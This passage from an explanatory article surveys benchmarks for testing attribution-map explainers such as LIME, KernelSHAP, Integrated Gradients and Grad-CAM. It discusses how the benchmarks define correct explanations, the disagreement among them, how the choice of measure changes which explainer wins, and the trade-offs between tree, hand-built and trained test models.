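The 16 benchmarks in the 2026 review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the correct explanation in three ways. Twelve rest on the assumption that a network trained to recognise an element must use that element, so a correct map should highlight only areas inside it. Some of these are mosaics of four photographs, where the importance for "dog" should fall on the photographs of dogs. Three benchmarks fix the importance of each element in advance, for example by making the label depend on whether circles cover more area than squares. The remaining benchmark, the original version of the bird test, measures importance by removing parts and observing how the trained network responds.

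The first two approaches have the blame problem, so it affects 15 of the 16 benchmarks. Twelve of the benchmarks also mark each pixel only as important or unimportant, so they can't be used to check the sizes of the values in an attribution.

The review found that different explainers come first on different benchmarks, although some never come first. It describes this as the disagreement problem recurring among the tests meant to solve it. The studies above show the same pattern. Integrated Gradients did best on the hand-built network and Guided Backpropagation on many textures, while XAI-TRIS had no clear winner. On CLEVR-XAI, which tests networks on questions about objects in a scene, LRP was among the best, according to BIFOLD's *Benchmarking neural network explanations*. Wojciech Samek helped create both LRP and CLEVR-XAI.

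The choice of measure can change the winner even when the network and the maps stay the same. These are the averages from the test on bird silhouettes:

| Explainer | Overlap, same formula as MIN (higher is better) | Separating important from random pixels (0.5 is chance) | Divergence from the correct map (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
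| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME came last of six explainers on the first measure and first on the other two. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti point out that LIME and KernelSHAP divide the image into super-pixels, which separate the bird from the background. They therefore get credit for leaving the background blank, even when they highlight the wrong part of the bird. The overlap scores also varied widely between images. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many images must have scored near 0 or 1. With that much variation, a difference of 0.09 between averages is weak evidence that one explainer is better than another.

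The review also predicted that networks designed to explain themselves would beat explainers that work from outside. Two benchmarks tested both kinds, and the prediction failed in one of them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that that benchmark's answers are reliable only for very accurate networks, so the blame problem may explain this result too.

### Trees, hand-built networks and trained networks

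The three kinds of test have different strengths:

| Model | Is the answer certain? | Which explainers can it test? | How close is it to models in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | The path is certain, but the weights depend on a chosen formula | Those that only need to run the model, such as LIME, SHAP and RISE | Far, because it tests single pixels and has no layers |
| Hand-built network | The calculation is certain, but the division of credit depends on a chosen rule | Gradient methods and, with convolutional layers, class activation maps as well | Closer, with the same kinds of layer but few concepts and hand-picked weights |
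| Network trained on a known rule | The rule is certain, but the network may not follow it | All of these, if the network is convolutional | Closest, though the images are usually simple |

For the tree and the hand-built network in the first two rows, the uncertainty is about how to divide the credit. A researcher can list several ways of dividing it, calculate each one exactly and see whether an explainer matches any of them. For the trained network in the third row, the researcher can't calculate the credit exactly because they don't know which pixels the network relied on.

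Hand-built networks also have a practical advantage over trees, because the same model can be used to test both LIME and Grad-CAM. But their weights follow a design simple enough for a person to write down, and training rarely produces such simple weights. Brandt and colleagues added pairs of weights that cancel out to make their network more like a trained one, and they acknowledge that they gave up realism to get known answers. As with other simple models, an explainer's failures on such a network are therefore more informative than its successes. If Grad-CAM marks three copies of a pattern when the hand-built network used only one, Grad-CAM is wrong, whereas a trained network might have used the extra copies.
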